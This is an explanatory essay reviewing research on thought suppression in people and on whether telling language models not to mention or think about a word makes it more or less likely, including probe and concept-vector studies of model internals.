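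### Training people to suppress their fears

Even if people can forget "roach", they might not be able to forget something that frightens them. Mamat and Anderson (2023) tested this in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, with 120 adults in 16 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Scientific American's *Suppressing an Onrush of Toxic Thoughts Might Improve Your Mental Health* reports that 43% of them already had worrying levels of anxiety and 24% probably already had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

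The participants first listed future events that they feared, hoped for or felt neutral about, and chose a cue word for each. Someone afraid that their parents would end up in hospital with COVID might choose "hospital". Mamat then trained them over video calls on three days. Each time a cue appeared, they had four seconds in which to acknowledge the event and then shut out every thought and image of it, without thinking of anything else instead. They did this 36 times for each event. One group of 61 people suppressed fears, and a control group of 59 suppressed neutral events, such as a visit to the optician.

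Straight after training, both groups recalled fewer details of the events they had suppressed than of similar events they had left alone. The suppressed events also became less vivid. Mamat and Anderson found little sign that suppressed fears had rebounded. Six of the 61 people in the fear group reported more vivid images of the suppressed fears after training, but five reported more vivid images of fears they hadn't suppressed.

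The people who suppressed fears also reported less worry and depression and greater well-being. On a combined measure of mental health, they improved more than the control group, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). Worry fell by about as much in the control group, so some of the improvement probably came from the training in general, from contact with the experimenter, or from expecting to get better.

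Three months later, the suppressed events were no harder to recall than the others and no less vivid. The two groups also no longer differed on the combined measure. But the fear group still reported less depression than before training, while the control group did not, and people who had started with more anxiety or post-traumatic stress showed larger lasting benefits. Extreme scores often move towards the average anyway, but this is unlikely to fully explain the larger benefits, because the control group did not show the same pattern. The sample is small for drawing conclusions about patients, as only 11 people in the fear group had probable PTSD.

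Oddly, the benefits lasted longer than the forgetting, possibly because people kept using the technique. At the three-month follow-up, 82% said they had used suppression on the fears they had trained with, although nobody had told them to. Participants may also have gained confidence from learning that they could suppress thoughts, which had surprised most of them.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Reactions* (2023), Luis Valero objects that the experimenter had no good way to tell whether people were keeping an event out of mind or reciting a poem. He also thinks that online sessions with a few people in each of many countries give too little control. Amanda Draheim, a psychologist quoted by Scientific American, worries that readers might try to suppress memories of a recent trauma, which research suggests may raise the risk of PTSD. The training was for feared future events, so it doesn't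 show that suppressing such memories would be safe.

The study also lacked a control group that saw reminders of their fears without trying to suppress anything, so it can't show how much suppression adds. The people who suppressed their fears saw such reminders repeatedly, much as patients in exposure therapy face the things they fear until their reactions weaken. Mamat and Anderson suggest that the training may combine suppression with this kind of learning.

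### What remains of a suppressed image

All of these tests depend on what people can recall or report. Joel Pearson's laboratory at UNSW has looked for traces of images that people thought they had kept out of mind. One method is binocular rivalry, in which each eye is shown a different picture and the person mainly sees one of them. If someone has just imagined something red, they are more likely to see a red picture than a green one.

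Kwok, Leys and colleagues used this effect in *Measuring Thought-Control Failure* (2019), which reports five experiments with 67 people in all. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Controlling Our Thoughts Is Harder Than It Seems*, the main experiment had 10 participants, who each completed more than 100 trials. They read a cue such as "red apple" or "green lime" and spent seven seconds either imagining it or trying not to. They pressed a key if the image came to mind while they were trying to keep it out. They then viewed a red picture with one eye and a green picture with the other, and said which colour was stronger.

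After trying not to imagine a red apple, people saw red more often than chance. This happened even when they had not reported imagining the apple, and so believed they had succeeded. When they avoided the apple by imagining a white cloud, the bias disappeared.

The white cloud result helps rule out the possibility that merely reading the words "red apple" made people more ready to see red. They read the same words before imagining the cloud, so reading alone can't explain the bias unless the cloud also cancelled its effect. Attention could also explain the bias, since people avoiding a red apple might still be watching for red. *Why indecisive trials matter* cites experiments in which shifts of attention were not enough to produce this kind of bias, but those experiments tested deliberate imagery.

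In *Decoding Nonconscious Thought Representations during Successful Thought Suppression*, the red apple and green broccoli study mentioned earlier, Koenig-Robert and Pearson (2020) looked in the brain for the trace of a suppressed thought. They trained their decoding algorithm on scans of people deliberately imagining the objects, so the trace it detected during suppression has something in common with ordinary imagery. Participants also had to avoid replacing the image with another thought. This ruled out the method that had worked with the white cloud and, according to UNSW, made the task harder.

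But people read the same words before imagining the object and before suppressing it, so some of what the algorithm picked up might have come from reading "red apple" and remembering it. A control group that read the words and then did something else would help test this, as a mention control does in an experiment on a language model.

The experiments didn't test whether these hidden traces led people to do anything they were trying to avoid. They measured a bias between two colours and a pattern in a brain scan, a few seconds after someone read the name of a fruit or vegetable. So they don't establish Pearson's argument that the traces make brute force a poor way to resist a cigarette or a drink. It would also help to know whether the bias is smaller when people succeed than when they report a failure, a comparison a reader suggested in a comment on the Association for Psychological Science's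 article.

Other brain recordings suggest that a trace can fade. In the study of unwanted scenes mentioned earlier, people saw a reminder of an unpleasant picture and tried not to retrieve it. The brain activity specific to that picture weakened after about half a second. After a little over a second, researchers could no longer detect it, and this lasted until the reminder disappeared. The two studies used different tasks and recording methods, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results. Perhaps people can stop a memory before it fully forms, but can't easily undo the effect of having just read the name of the thing they must avoid.

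### Why the two methods disagree

Part of the disagreement between white bear and think/no-think studies may not be real, because rebound may be very small or absent. Studies of both kinds mostly find that people can keep a thought out while they are still trying to. In the think/no-think task, unwanted words intrude less often with practice. Niczyporuk reports that people who have more intrusions in one task also tend to have more in the other, at least during practice.

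If the later difference is real, it may come from what people have to stop. A student avoiding a white bear has several minutes with nothing else to do, and almost anything could lead back to the bear. A student avoiding "roach" knows when the reminder will come and has to resist it for only four seconds before moving on to another word. Stopping one cue from bringing back one memory is a narrower task than controlling a free stream of thought. Mamat and Anderson think it is also closer to everyday life, where reminders often set off unwanted thoughts. That seems right for thoughts set off by a song or a photograph, but less so for a worry that keeps someone awake in a dark room with no obvious reminder.

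Naming the bear in the instructions may also matter, but it can't explain the whole difference. A student also knows exactly what to avoid when "roach" slips into mind, yet Niczyporuk points to studies in which such slips trigger the process that leads to forgetting.

The measures also differ. People report thoughts of the white bear as they arise, but in the think/no-think task they have to recall "roach" on request. A thought could become harder to recall on request and still come to mind uninvited, or stop coming to mind and still be easy to recall. A memory test would be of little use for the white bear, because people will remember what they have just spent five minutes avoiding. But researchers could let people think freely after the think/no-think task and count how often "roach" comes to mind unprompted.

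## Does telling a model not to mention a word make the word more likely?

Developers often write bans that name the thing they want a model to avoid, much as Wegner's instructions named the white bear. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) analyzed prompts that programmers had written into their software and found at least one negative instruction in about 31% of the prompts. In one case, described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models habitually used goblins and other creatures in metaphors because a training process had rewarded it. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the instruction forbids goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons by name. OpenAI's account has no figures for how often goblins appeared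 with and without the instruction.

The study that most directly applies the white bear idea to language models concludes that telling a model not to mention a word makes the word more likely. But its measurements have other explanations, and most tests of what models write suggest that the instruction makes the word less likely.

### ReboundBench

Mann and colleagues built ReboundBench, a set of about 5,000 prompts that each introduce a topic, tell the model not to mention a target word, and continue with distracting text. In one example, the topic is animals on a farm, the target is "sheep", and the distracting text is about cows and pigs. The researchers then measured the probability that the model's next word would be "sheep".

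The researchers used three kinds of distracting text. Semantic distractors were coherent text about the topic, syntactic distractors were grammatical filler with little content, and repetition distractors restated the surrounding text without naming the target. The text ranged from 0 to 1,024 tokens long. To compare models, they ranked the lengths within each model and called the result load (ℓ), which runs from 0 for the shortest text to 1 for the longest.

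Mann and colleagues tested nine openly available models, from GPT-2 Small, released in 2019, to GPT-OSS-20B, released in 2025. In eight of them, the banned word was more probable soon after the ban than after a lot of distracting text. Mann and colleagues call this ironic rebound. Psychologists would call it immediate enhancement in people, because the ban is still in force, whereas Wegner and colleagues measured rebound after suppression had ended.

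GPT-OSS-20B was the exception, showing little rebound or even the reverse. On a measure of total rebound, it scored at most 0.15, while the other eight models scored between 0.21 and 4.35. Mann and colleagues suggest the cause may be its design or a larger share of synthetic training data. Another possibility is that GPT-OSS-20B is designed for prompts in a special chat format, which the published template doesn't include.

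At least five of the other models, including GPT-2 Small and Bloom-560M, had been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. For a model like that, "Do not mention sheep" is a sentence in a document, and the next sentence could easily be about sheep. Results from these models are therefore weak evidence about whether a chatbot can obey such an instruction.

### What the two measures compare

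Mann and colleagues define two measures. The surprisal difference compares the target's probability at a given load with its average at the highest loads:

Δs(ℓ) = log₂ p(target | ℓ) − average of log₂ p(target) over prompts with ℓ ≥ 0.95

The answer is in bits, and each extra bit means that the probability has doubled. A positive number counts as rebound.

The suppression score compares a forbidding prompt with a neutral prompt of the same length L that leaves out the instruction:

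S(L) = average of [log p(target | neutral prompt, L) − log p(target | forbidding prompt, L)]

Here a negative number counts as rebound. But the neutral prompt never names the target, so the score needs a mention control beside it. Suppose a model gave these probabilities:

| What the prompt about farm animals adds | Probability of "sheep" | Change from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about sheep | 0.001 | |
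| "My uncle keeps sheep." | 0.006 | +2.58 bits |
| "Do not mention sheep." | 0.004 | +2 bits |

The prohibition lowered the word's probability by a third, even though the probability rose overall from 0.001 to 0.004. Naming sheep added 2.58 bits and the prohibition subtracted 0.58, leaving a net rise of 2 bits that, taken alone, would count as a rebound.

The surprisal difference has a similar problem. Its baseline is the same kind of prompt with the ban placed hundreds of tokens earlier. Mann and colleagues expected the instruction's effect to have worn off at that distance, leaving the model's natural probability for the word, but the effect of having read the word would have worn off too. If contextual entrainment fades with distance, "sheep" would be most probable straight after the instruction and become less probable as more sentences about cows and pigs followed. The surprisal difference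 would start high and fall towards zero, which is roughly what happened in the eight models. Recent mention alone could therefore produce the main result. Replacing "Do not mention sheep" with "My uncle keeps sheep" throughout ReboundBench would test this.

Mann and colleagues also write that rebound "intensifies with longer or semantic distractors". The surprisal difference can't keep growing with length, because it has to average zero across the prompts with the most text. It could rise at first and fall later, but the detailed results show an early fall. In all but one combination of model and text type, rebound had dropped to half its peak by a load between 0.04 and 0.23. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B with repetition, which showed no positive rebound. In a later version for the Cognitive Science Society, Mann and colleagues left the claim about length out of the abstract.

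The claim that semantic distractors cause the strongest rebound and that repetition helps suppression is true on average, but the pattern varies across models. Semantic text produced the most total rebound in five of the nine models, while in Bloom-560M repetition produced slightly more than semantic text (4.35 against 4.26). Semantic text could also raise the target's probability without any ban, since a passage about cows and pigs makes "sheep" a likely next word. The target's probability also depends on where the text stops. "Sheep" fits after "the farmer also keeps" but not after "the farmer also", and the three kinds of text may differ in how often they stop where a noun fits.

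If longer text is a heavier load, the early fall is also the opposite of what ironic process theory predicts, because load is supposed to make suppression fail in people. But adding text is a poor substitute for having a person rehearse a nine-digit number. Extra text moves the instruction further away, whereas rehearsing a number takes attention away from the instruction while the person is trying to follow it.

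### The attention heads

Mann and colleagues also looked for the parts of a model that cause the effect. They switched off the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has just over 1,000, and measured how the probability of the forbidden word changed. If the probability falls when a head is off, that head normally raises it.

The researchers found that 26.7% of the attention heads raised the forbidden word's probability, 29.7% lowered it, and the rest made no real difference. Just 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. Heads in the early layers tended to lower the probability. The heads that lowered it most were around layers 8 to 13, and those that raised it most were around layers 12 to 17. The researchers describe this as a struggle in which the model first suppresses the word and then partly reverses that suppression.

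A simpler reading is that some heads copy words from earlier in the prompt and others suppress copying. A copying head would make "sheep" more likely after "Do not mention sheep", but also after "My uncle keeps sheep". Switching heads off only in prompts that forbid a word can't show whether a head responds to the prohibition or just to the word. Repeating the experiment with prompts that mention the word without forbidding it could show whether any head makes the word more likely only when it is forbidden. The researchers ran this analysis on one model, so it is unclear whether other models have heads with the same roles.

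Models that separated neutral from negative statements about a concept more sharply had longer-lasting rebound, with a correlation of about 0.44. With nine models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

### Pink elephants and the word "not"

The idea that bans backfire in language models predates ReboundBench. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) used the term "Pink Elephant Problem" for the task of getting a chatbot to avoid one topic and discuss another, such as British universities instead of American ones. According to the paper, naming a topic in the prompt made models more likely to bring it up, even when the prompt forbade it. The researchers then trained a model on synthetic examples of the task, and it learned to obey bans on topics specified only in the prompt, so the problem was at least partly due to training.

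Models of that period also had trouble with negation in general. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues in which GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT often responded as if the negation weren't there. Larger models did no better, and sometimes worse, unless they had been trained to follow instructions.

Models do respond to the word "not". *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer to matched positive and negated prompts. Most models were nearly perfect on the positive prompts and much worse on the negated ones. Adding the negation still consistently moved the probabilities in the right direction, but often by too little to change which answer was more likely.

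Newer models still make these mistakes. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models ordinary questions and then negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

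The question about Spain doesn't contain the word "Madrid", so a model that answers "Madrid" is drawing on what it knows about Spain, not copying from the prompt. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues found that, inside several of the open models, negation weakened the retrieval of the original answer and strengthened a default alternative of the same type, such as Paris. Models failed when the weakening was too slight, or when the default was itself the answer to avoid. According to the accounts of human negation that the researchers cite, people first bring the original meaning to mind and then use it to work out what to exclude.

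Some reported failures are partly due to how answers are scored. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), open models disagreed with the statement "They should NOT rob the store" 80% of the time, which looks like an endorsement of robbery. Commercial models did so much less often. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) also used negated statements about moral dilemmas, but had people read the answers in full. With one of the more convoluted wordings, 45.6% of the apparent endorsements came with reasoning that opposed the action or refused to support it, because the yes-or-no format had confused the models.

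All of these experiments test whether a model can work out what a negated sentence means. But a ban such as "Do not mention sheep" is easy to understand, so any difficulty lies in following it while writing about a farm.

### What happens in the text that models write

The most detailed data on bans that fail come from Rana, who gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer and forbade that answer. Rana first measured P₀, the probability of the word without the ban, and then collected 16 answers to each prompt with the ban in place. The chance of a violation followed this curve:

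p(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

The model broke the ban in 5% of answers for words it was unlikely to use anyway (P₀ below 0.2) and in 44% for words it was very likely to use (P₀ of 0.8 or more). The curve shows averages, and individual prompts varied widely around it.

Without the ban, the model would have used these words at least 80% of the time, so a violation rate of 44% does not mean that the ban backfired. Even without allowing for the effect of naming the word, the ban raised its probability in only about 410 of the 2,500 prompts, or 16%. Where bans failed, the most common pattern was that the word's probability had fallen, but not by enough to keep the model from using it.

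In longer answers, too, models were more likely to avoid words when told to. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two models play Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. They used 194 cards from an Italian edition and counted a description as avoiding the forbidden words only if it also avoided words with the same root. When the prompt left out the forbidden words, between 25% and 34% of the descriptions happened to avoid them. When the prompt named and forbade them, the figure rose to 91% for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-OSS-20B, the exception in ReboundBench, it rose to 72% without reasoning and 97% with it.

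Taboo is a demanding test because the forbidden words are the ones a player would most naturally use. Even so, the models broke the rules less often once they had seen the list. Any effect of naming the words was much smaller than the effect of forbidding them.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested something closer to cognitive load. She gave 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, one to twelve instructions to follow in the same piece of writing. The models obeyed a ban on a word 98% of the time when it was the only instruction, and about 90% of the time across all the prompts. Compliance with an instruction to write an exact number of paragraphs fell from 100% to 40%.

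The ban was among the last instructions to fail. It should have been among the first if it depended on an effortful search for other things to say, as ironic process theory proposes for people. Vasileva's explanation is that counting requires a model to keep track of the whole text, while leaving out a word doesn't. The 98% probably overstates how well the models obey a ban, though, because many of the forbidden words might not have appeared anyway. Unlike the Taboo experiment, this one didn't measure how often they would have appeared without the ban.

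Negative wording may make an instruction harder to follow, apart from naming a target, but sentence length and word order also affect compliance. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models in several ways for answers of an exact length. Nine models complied 54.9% of the time with "Answer using exactly eight words" and its equivalents for other lengths, but only 33.8% of the time with "Avoid using any number of words other than eight". Compliance was almost as low, 36.7%, with a positive sentence that put the number at the end, and was 48.2% with a positive sentence that was longer. In a related comparison with eleven models, the double negative "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words" did as well as the plain request. A comparison between a ban and a positive instruction therefore needs to match their length and word order before attributing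 any difference to the ban.

### A ban compared with a mention

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, came close to running a mention control on recent models. They put a word in the prompt and asked the model for a short story. Then they showed the model two stories written from prompts with different words and asked which one went with a particular word. Random guessing would score 50%, so a higher score means the word left traces in the story.

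One version of the prompt contained only "Your word is" and the word. Another called the word a secret and told the model not to mention, refer to or hint at it. A third told the model to avoid any theme or image that someone might associate with the word.

| Model | Word given, no ban | Told not to reveal it | Told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97–100% | 79% | 27% |
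| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97–100% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97–100% | 71% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 78% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 42% | 9% |

The secret word never appeared in a story, but its meaning often did. When the word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a woman who finds an old stringed instrument and draws a bow across it. Ramnauth and Scassellati give a similar example, in which a description of a kitchen drifts to chopping.

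In Holtzman and West's comparison, telling a model not to reveal a word reduced the traces of that word in four of the five models and made no difference in Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that the ban doesn't force the model to leak the word, as they argue it does. The traces that remained under the ban came mostly from having the word in the prompt.

They also present the third version as evidence of something related to ironic rebound. A score well below 50% means that the guesser usually picked the wrong story, because the right one looked even less like the word than a story about something else. When told to avoid everything associated with "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 overcorrected and wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives at over ninety. An observer who knows about this overcorrection can use it to work out the secret, which matters for confidential information, but the forbidden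 idea has still become less prominent in the text. When guessers had to name the secret word, with up to 20 tries, the stronger instruction cut their successes from 45 in 210 to 2 in 210.

However, a model that reads "Your word is violin" just before a request for a story may reasonably take the violin as the story's subject. Removing that suggestion could explain some of the drop in the second column. A passing remark about a neighbour's violin would be a more neutral control.

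Model size also matters. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters left no detectable traces of the secret word, but one with 70 billion unexpectedly revealed it 84% of the time. Liu and Chu had found that entrainment shrinks as models grow. Both results could hold if larger models are less likely to copy a word from the prompt but better at picking up its meaning and building a story around it. If so, the small models in ReboundBench are a poor guide to larger ones, in which a banned word is more likely to affect the choice of subject than to appear in the text.

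The task also mattered. The secret word left no traces in short jokes from any of the five models, because a short joke gives the word little room to have an influence. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words.

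## What happens inside a model that is told not to think about something?

Telling a model to avoid a word usually makes the model less likely to write it, but the concept may remain in the model's internal representations. If it does, the instruction could be keeping it there, or the model could simply be retaining a word it has read. Several research groups have tried to find out by looking for the concept in those representations.

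### Probes and concept vectors

A probe converts the list of numbers that a model computes for a token at a given layer into a score between 0 and 1. To make one for "white bear", researchers collect sentences about white bears and similar sentences without them, record the model's numbers for each, and find the weights that best separate the two sets. Ramnauth and Scassellati used the standard formula:

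score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the model's list of numbers, w holds a weight for each of them, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. On new sentences, a probe scored a sentence with the concept higher than one without it about 86% to 92% of the time, depending on which tokens the researchers used.

A high score means the numbers resemble those the model produces for sentences about white bears. The ideas of snow and ice could also produce a high score, so some of the sentences without the bear were about seals and frozen shorelines.

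A concept vector takes less work. Lindsey made one for "aquariums" by giving a Claude model the request "Tell me about aquariums" and recording its numbers just before it answered. He did the same for 100 other words and subtracted their average, which removes whatever all such requests have in common:

v(aquariums) = h(aquariums) − average of h(other words)

To see how strongly the model represents aquariums at some later token, he compared the direction of its numbers there with the direction of the vector:

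cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (|h| × |v|)

The result is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Lindsey acknowledges that the vectors are imperfect and may carry meanings besides the intended one.

Neither method shows whether the model uses the concept, so Lindsey also added concept vectors to the internal numbers of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, they noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. So a concept vector can affect what a model says, though a faint trace of the same vector may have no effect.

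### What a ban leaves in the text

Ramnauth and Scassellati chose 17 concepts, from white bears and knives to religion and fraud, and wrote 136 openings such as "Describe an arctic environment." They used each opening in five versions: alone, with a request to include the concept, with a ban on naming it, with a ban on describing it, and with a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers. They ran most of their tests on Llama-3.1-8B and repeated the main probe test on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT. They also scored how close in meaning each text was to the concept.

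| What followed the opening | Texts that named the concept | Average similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Ban on something unrelated | 12.3% | 0.299 |
| Ban on the concept | 0% | 0.284 |
| Request to include the concept | 48.3% | 0.395 |

The zero probably overstates how well the model obeyed. Ramnauth and Scassellati discarded texts that broke the ban, and their table lists 375 texts for the ban on the concept but 408 for each of the other three conditions. If the 33 missing texts are the ones they discarded, the model broke the ban in about 8% of texts, not much below the 10% that named the concept when nothing in the prompt had raised it.

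In matched comparisons, texts the model wrote under the ban were slightly closer in meaning to the concept than texts it wrote from the opening alone. The difference was 0.012, or 0.23 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of asking for the concept. The difference was larger for some concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm. When the model was told not to mention self-harm, it often wrote about crisis management and safety planning instead.

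However, texts written under a ban on white bears were also slightly less bear-like than texts written under an unrelated ban, such as one on flowers. If adding any ban changes how the model writes, that could explain the small drift without any lingering thought of the bear.

Neither comparison is quite fair, because only when the prompt had forbidden the concept did the researchers remove texts that named it. About 12% of the texts under the unrelated ban named the concept, which presumably raised that condition's average. Leaving them out might close or reverse the gap with that condition, while leaving out the 10% that named it when the prompt was the opening alone would widen the gap there. Comparing only texts that never name the concept would settle whether the ban raises or lowers the average.

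### Is the probe detecting the ban or the name?

The probes found much larger differences than the texts did. Overall, the concept was easiest to detect when the prompt requested it, somewhat harder when the prompt forbade it, and much harder when the prompt never raised it. These are average scores for Llama-3.1-8B, using the tokens associated with the concept:

| Layer | Never raised | Forbidden | Requested |
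|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.219 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 |
| 12 | 0.140 | 0.830 | 0.903 |
| 20 | 0.237 | 0.863 | 0.901 |
| 32 | 0.258 | 0.846 | 0.870 |

At layer 0, attention has not yet combined "white bear" with "do not" or "include", so the two instructions give identical scores. By layer 12, the instruction can affect the score, and the concept scores lower when it is forbidden than when it is requested.

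At layer 4, the forbidden concept scores slightly higher than the requested one, as in the first-layer averages given earlier. Ramnauth and Scassellati chose these layers because the difference between a forbidden concept and an absent one was largest there, which biases the selection toward high scores for forbidden concepts.

Using only the last token produces a larger reversal at layer 3. The forbidden concept scores 0.667, the requested one 0.366 and the absent one 0.389. The wording of the prompts may explain what looks like a strong white bear effect. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the name, while "Include white bear in the description" continues for three more words. At such an early layer, information about the name may not have reached the end of the longer sentence. This would also explain why the requested concept scores no higher than the absent one.

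Ramnauth and Scassellati do not claim to have found the full human effect. They reasoned that a real equivalent would make a forbidden concept easier to detect than a requested one, and this did not happen consistently. Their standard is demanding, like Wang and colleagues' comparison of suppressing with concentrating, but they had no mention control, so they couldn't test a weaker one.

A more basic objection is that the averages over all tokens include the prompt, which names the concept. A probe applied to "Do not mention white bear" is working correctly if it detects a white bear, but its score there is little evidence of what the model does afterwards.

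Ramnauth and Scassellati's reply is the version that forbids only a description, in which the probe still detected the concept much more readily than when the prompt didn't raise it. The order was the same in all three models:

| Model | Never raised | Forbidden by description | Requested by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.138 | 0.553 | 0.772 |
| Mistral | 0.088 | 0.459 | 0.550 |
| Gemma | 0.131 | 0.537 | 0.708 |

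This rules out an explanation based only on the spelling of the name. But the description still supplies the idea, whether the prompt forbids the animal or asks for a poem about it. To show that the concept persists, researchers would need to look only at what the model computes after it finishes reading the prompt.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also measured how much attention the model paid to the tokens associated with the concept. On average, it paid slightly less when the concept was forbidden than when it was requested. A few attention heads in the middle layers did the opposite, the strongest of them in layer 14. Mann and colleagues had studied a similar model and found that some heads in roughly the same layers raised the probability of a forbidden word. But attention to a word can help a model avoid it as well as use it, so the overlap doesn't show that these heads undermine the ban.

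### Copying a sentence with something else in mind

Lindsey's experiment measures only the tokens of the response, which avoids the problem of reading the prompt. A Claude model had to write a given sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and nothing else. In one version of the prompt, the model was also told to think about aquariums while writing, and in another it was told not to. Lindsey then measured how closely the model's activations at each word matched the vector for aquariums. Since the sentence was the same in both versions and had nothing to do with aquariums, any difference had to come from the instruction.

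The experiment used 50 sentences and 50 words to think about, and covered nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. In every model, the word was represented more strongly when the model was told to think about it than when it was told not to. The gap usually appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the final ones. The strength of the representation varied from token to token, peaking sharply on some words of the sentence.

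Most models also represented the word slightly above baseline when told not to think about it. This is the closest result in the experiment to people thinking of a white bear after being told not to. But the baseline consisted of vectors for unrelated words that weren't in the prompt, so the difference could come from "aquariums" appearing there. Lindsey finds such carryover unsurprising, because some attention heads probably pick up a little from earlier words regardless of the instructions.

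Incentives worked almost as well as direct instructions on Opus 4.1. Lindsey replaced the instruction with a statement that the model would be rewarded, or that it would be punished, if it thought about aquariums. The model had to infer from the consequence whether to think about them. Its internal response therefore doesn't depend on a particular phrase such as "don't think".

### How much of the concept remains?

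Lindsey's experiment has no prompt without the word, so it can't directly show how much of the word's representation remains under "don't think". *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, adds this condition. In the replication, the model wrote the sentence itself, and the author discarded responses that differed from the requested sentence. These made up 712 of 2,500 responses under "think" but only 4 of 2,500 under "don't think". Most of the discarded "think" responses included the concept in the sentence.

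On a measure like Lindsey's, an instruction not to think about a word scored barely higher than a prompt that didn't mention the word. An instruction to think about the word raised the score at least ten times as much.

The author also used a tool that turns a model's internal numbers into a written description, and had GPT-4.1 rate how clearly each description referred to the concept on a scale from 0 to 100. This covered 8 concepts and 16 sentences:

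| Prompt | Average score per token | Average of the highest score in each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Think about the word | 54.4 | 91.4 |
| Don't think about the word | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| Word never mentioned | 0.04 | 0.2 |

The average under "don't think" is 30 times the average when the word is never mentioned, but only about 2% of the average under "think". Someone could fairly describe the result as a clear residue or as an almost complete success, depending on which row they compared it with.

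When the word was "blood" and the sentence was "They watched the sunset from the rooftop", the concept was strongest at words such as "the", where "blood" could have come next. This suggests that when the model is told to think about a word, the method partly measures a weak tendency to say it.

*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* repeated Lindsey's experiment on 14 open models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. In all of them, the concept was represented more strongly under "think" than under "don't think". Under "don't think", its representation was close to the baseline but often slightly above it. A more forceful instruction, "Whatever you do, do not think about" the word, gave no more control. The picture test in *Did I See It or Think It?* found the same gap between the two instructions, but no consistent gap for an unrelated concept.

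A newer experiment on Claude found that more of the forbidden thought remained. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method that finds, for each word in Claude's vocabulary, the internal pattern that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. Researchers can use these patterns to list words that are active inside the model but absent from its text. When Claude copied a sentence about a painting while instructed to concentrate on citrus fruits, the list included "orange" and "fruits".

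When researchers told Claude not to think about a concept, the concept was less active inside the model than when they told Claude to think about it, but much more active than when they never mentioned it. Anthropic compares this to people who are told not to think of a white bear and think of it anyway. But the researchers didn't test what happens when the concept is mentioned without an instruction to think about it or avoid it, so the extra activity could come from just reading the word. The same could be true of the human study that decoded suppressed images of apples and broccoli.

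The words "damn" and "failure" also frequently became active alongside the forbidden concept. Anthropic interprets this as Claude apparently recognising its own lapse, which would resemble the monitoring process in Wegner's theory. Claude may instead have learned to associate the instruction with failure, since much human writing describes people trying and failing not to think of something. If Claude is monitoring itself, "failure" should become active after the forbidden concept does, and more strongly when the concept is stronger, whereas a learned association could activate "failure" as soon as Claude has read the instruction.

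Researchers could also remove the internal pattern for "failure" to see whether it helps Claude suppress the forbidden concept. Anthropic's team made a similar change in a different task. They asked Claude to think of a sport silently, then replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", and Claude said that it had been thinking of rugby. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside reviewer invited by Anthropic accepted the main claims and expected the method to be useful in practice, but in limited ways, such as suggesting explanations for unusual behaviour.

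It isn't clear why Claude keeps more of a forbidden concept than Gemma does, because the models, prompts and measures all differ. Avoiding the concept was also easy in all of these experiments, since a model copying a sentence about a clock has no opportunity to write about aquariums. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a model may need to keep a forbidden concept active to check that its writing avoids it. If so, a simple copying task may not require that check.

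Gemma faced a real conflict four times, when the sentence it was asked to write contained the forbidden concept. Told not to think about bread while writing "Fresh bread was baking in the oven", it wrote "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment". It turned "covered with snow" into "covered with white". The model had to detect the concept in the sentence and work around it, so a check for the concept would be most likely to leave a trace in these cases. The author excluded these responses from the analysis because they didn't match the requested sentences. An experiment built around such conflicts would better test whether avoidance depends on keeping the concept active.

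### How an instruction could change a representation

Lindsey proposes a simple mechanism. The instruction "think about aquariums" may lead the model to mark "aquariums" as worth attending to. As the model writes each later word, its attention heads pick up more information from "aquariums" and carry it forward. "Don't think about aquariums" would mark the word as less worth attending to, so the heads would pick up less. An incentive could mark the word in the same way. Models probably developed this ability because people often tell them which subjects to write about, and the instruction to "think" would draw on it.

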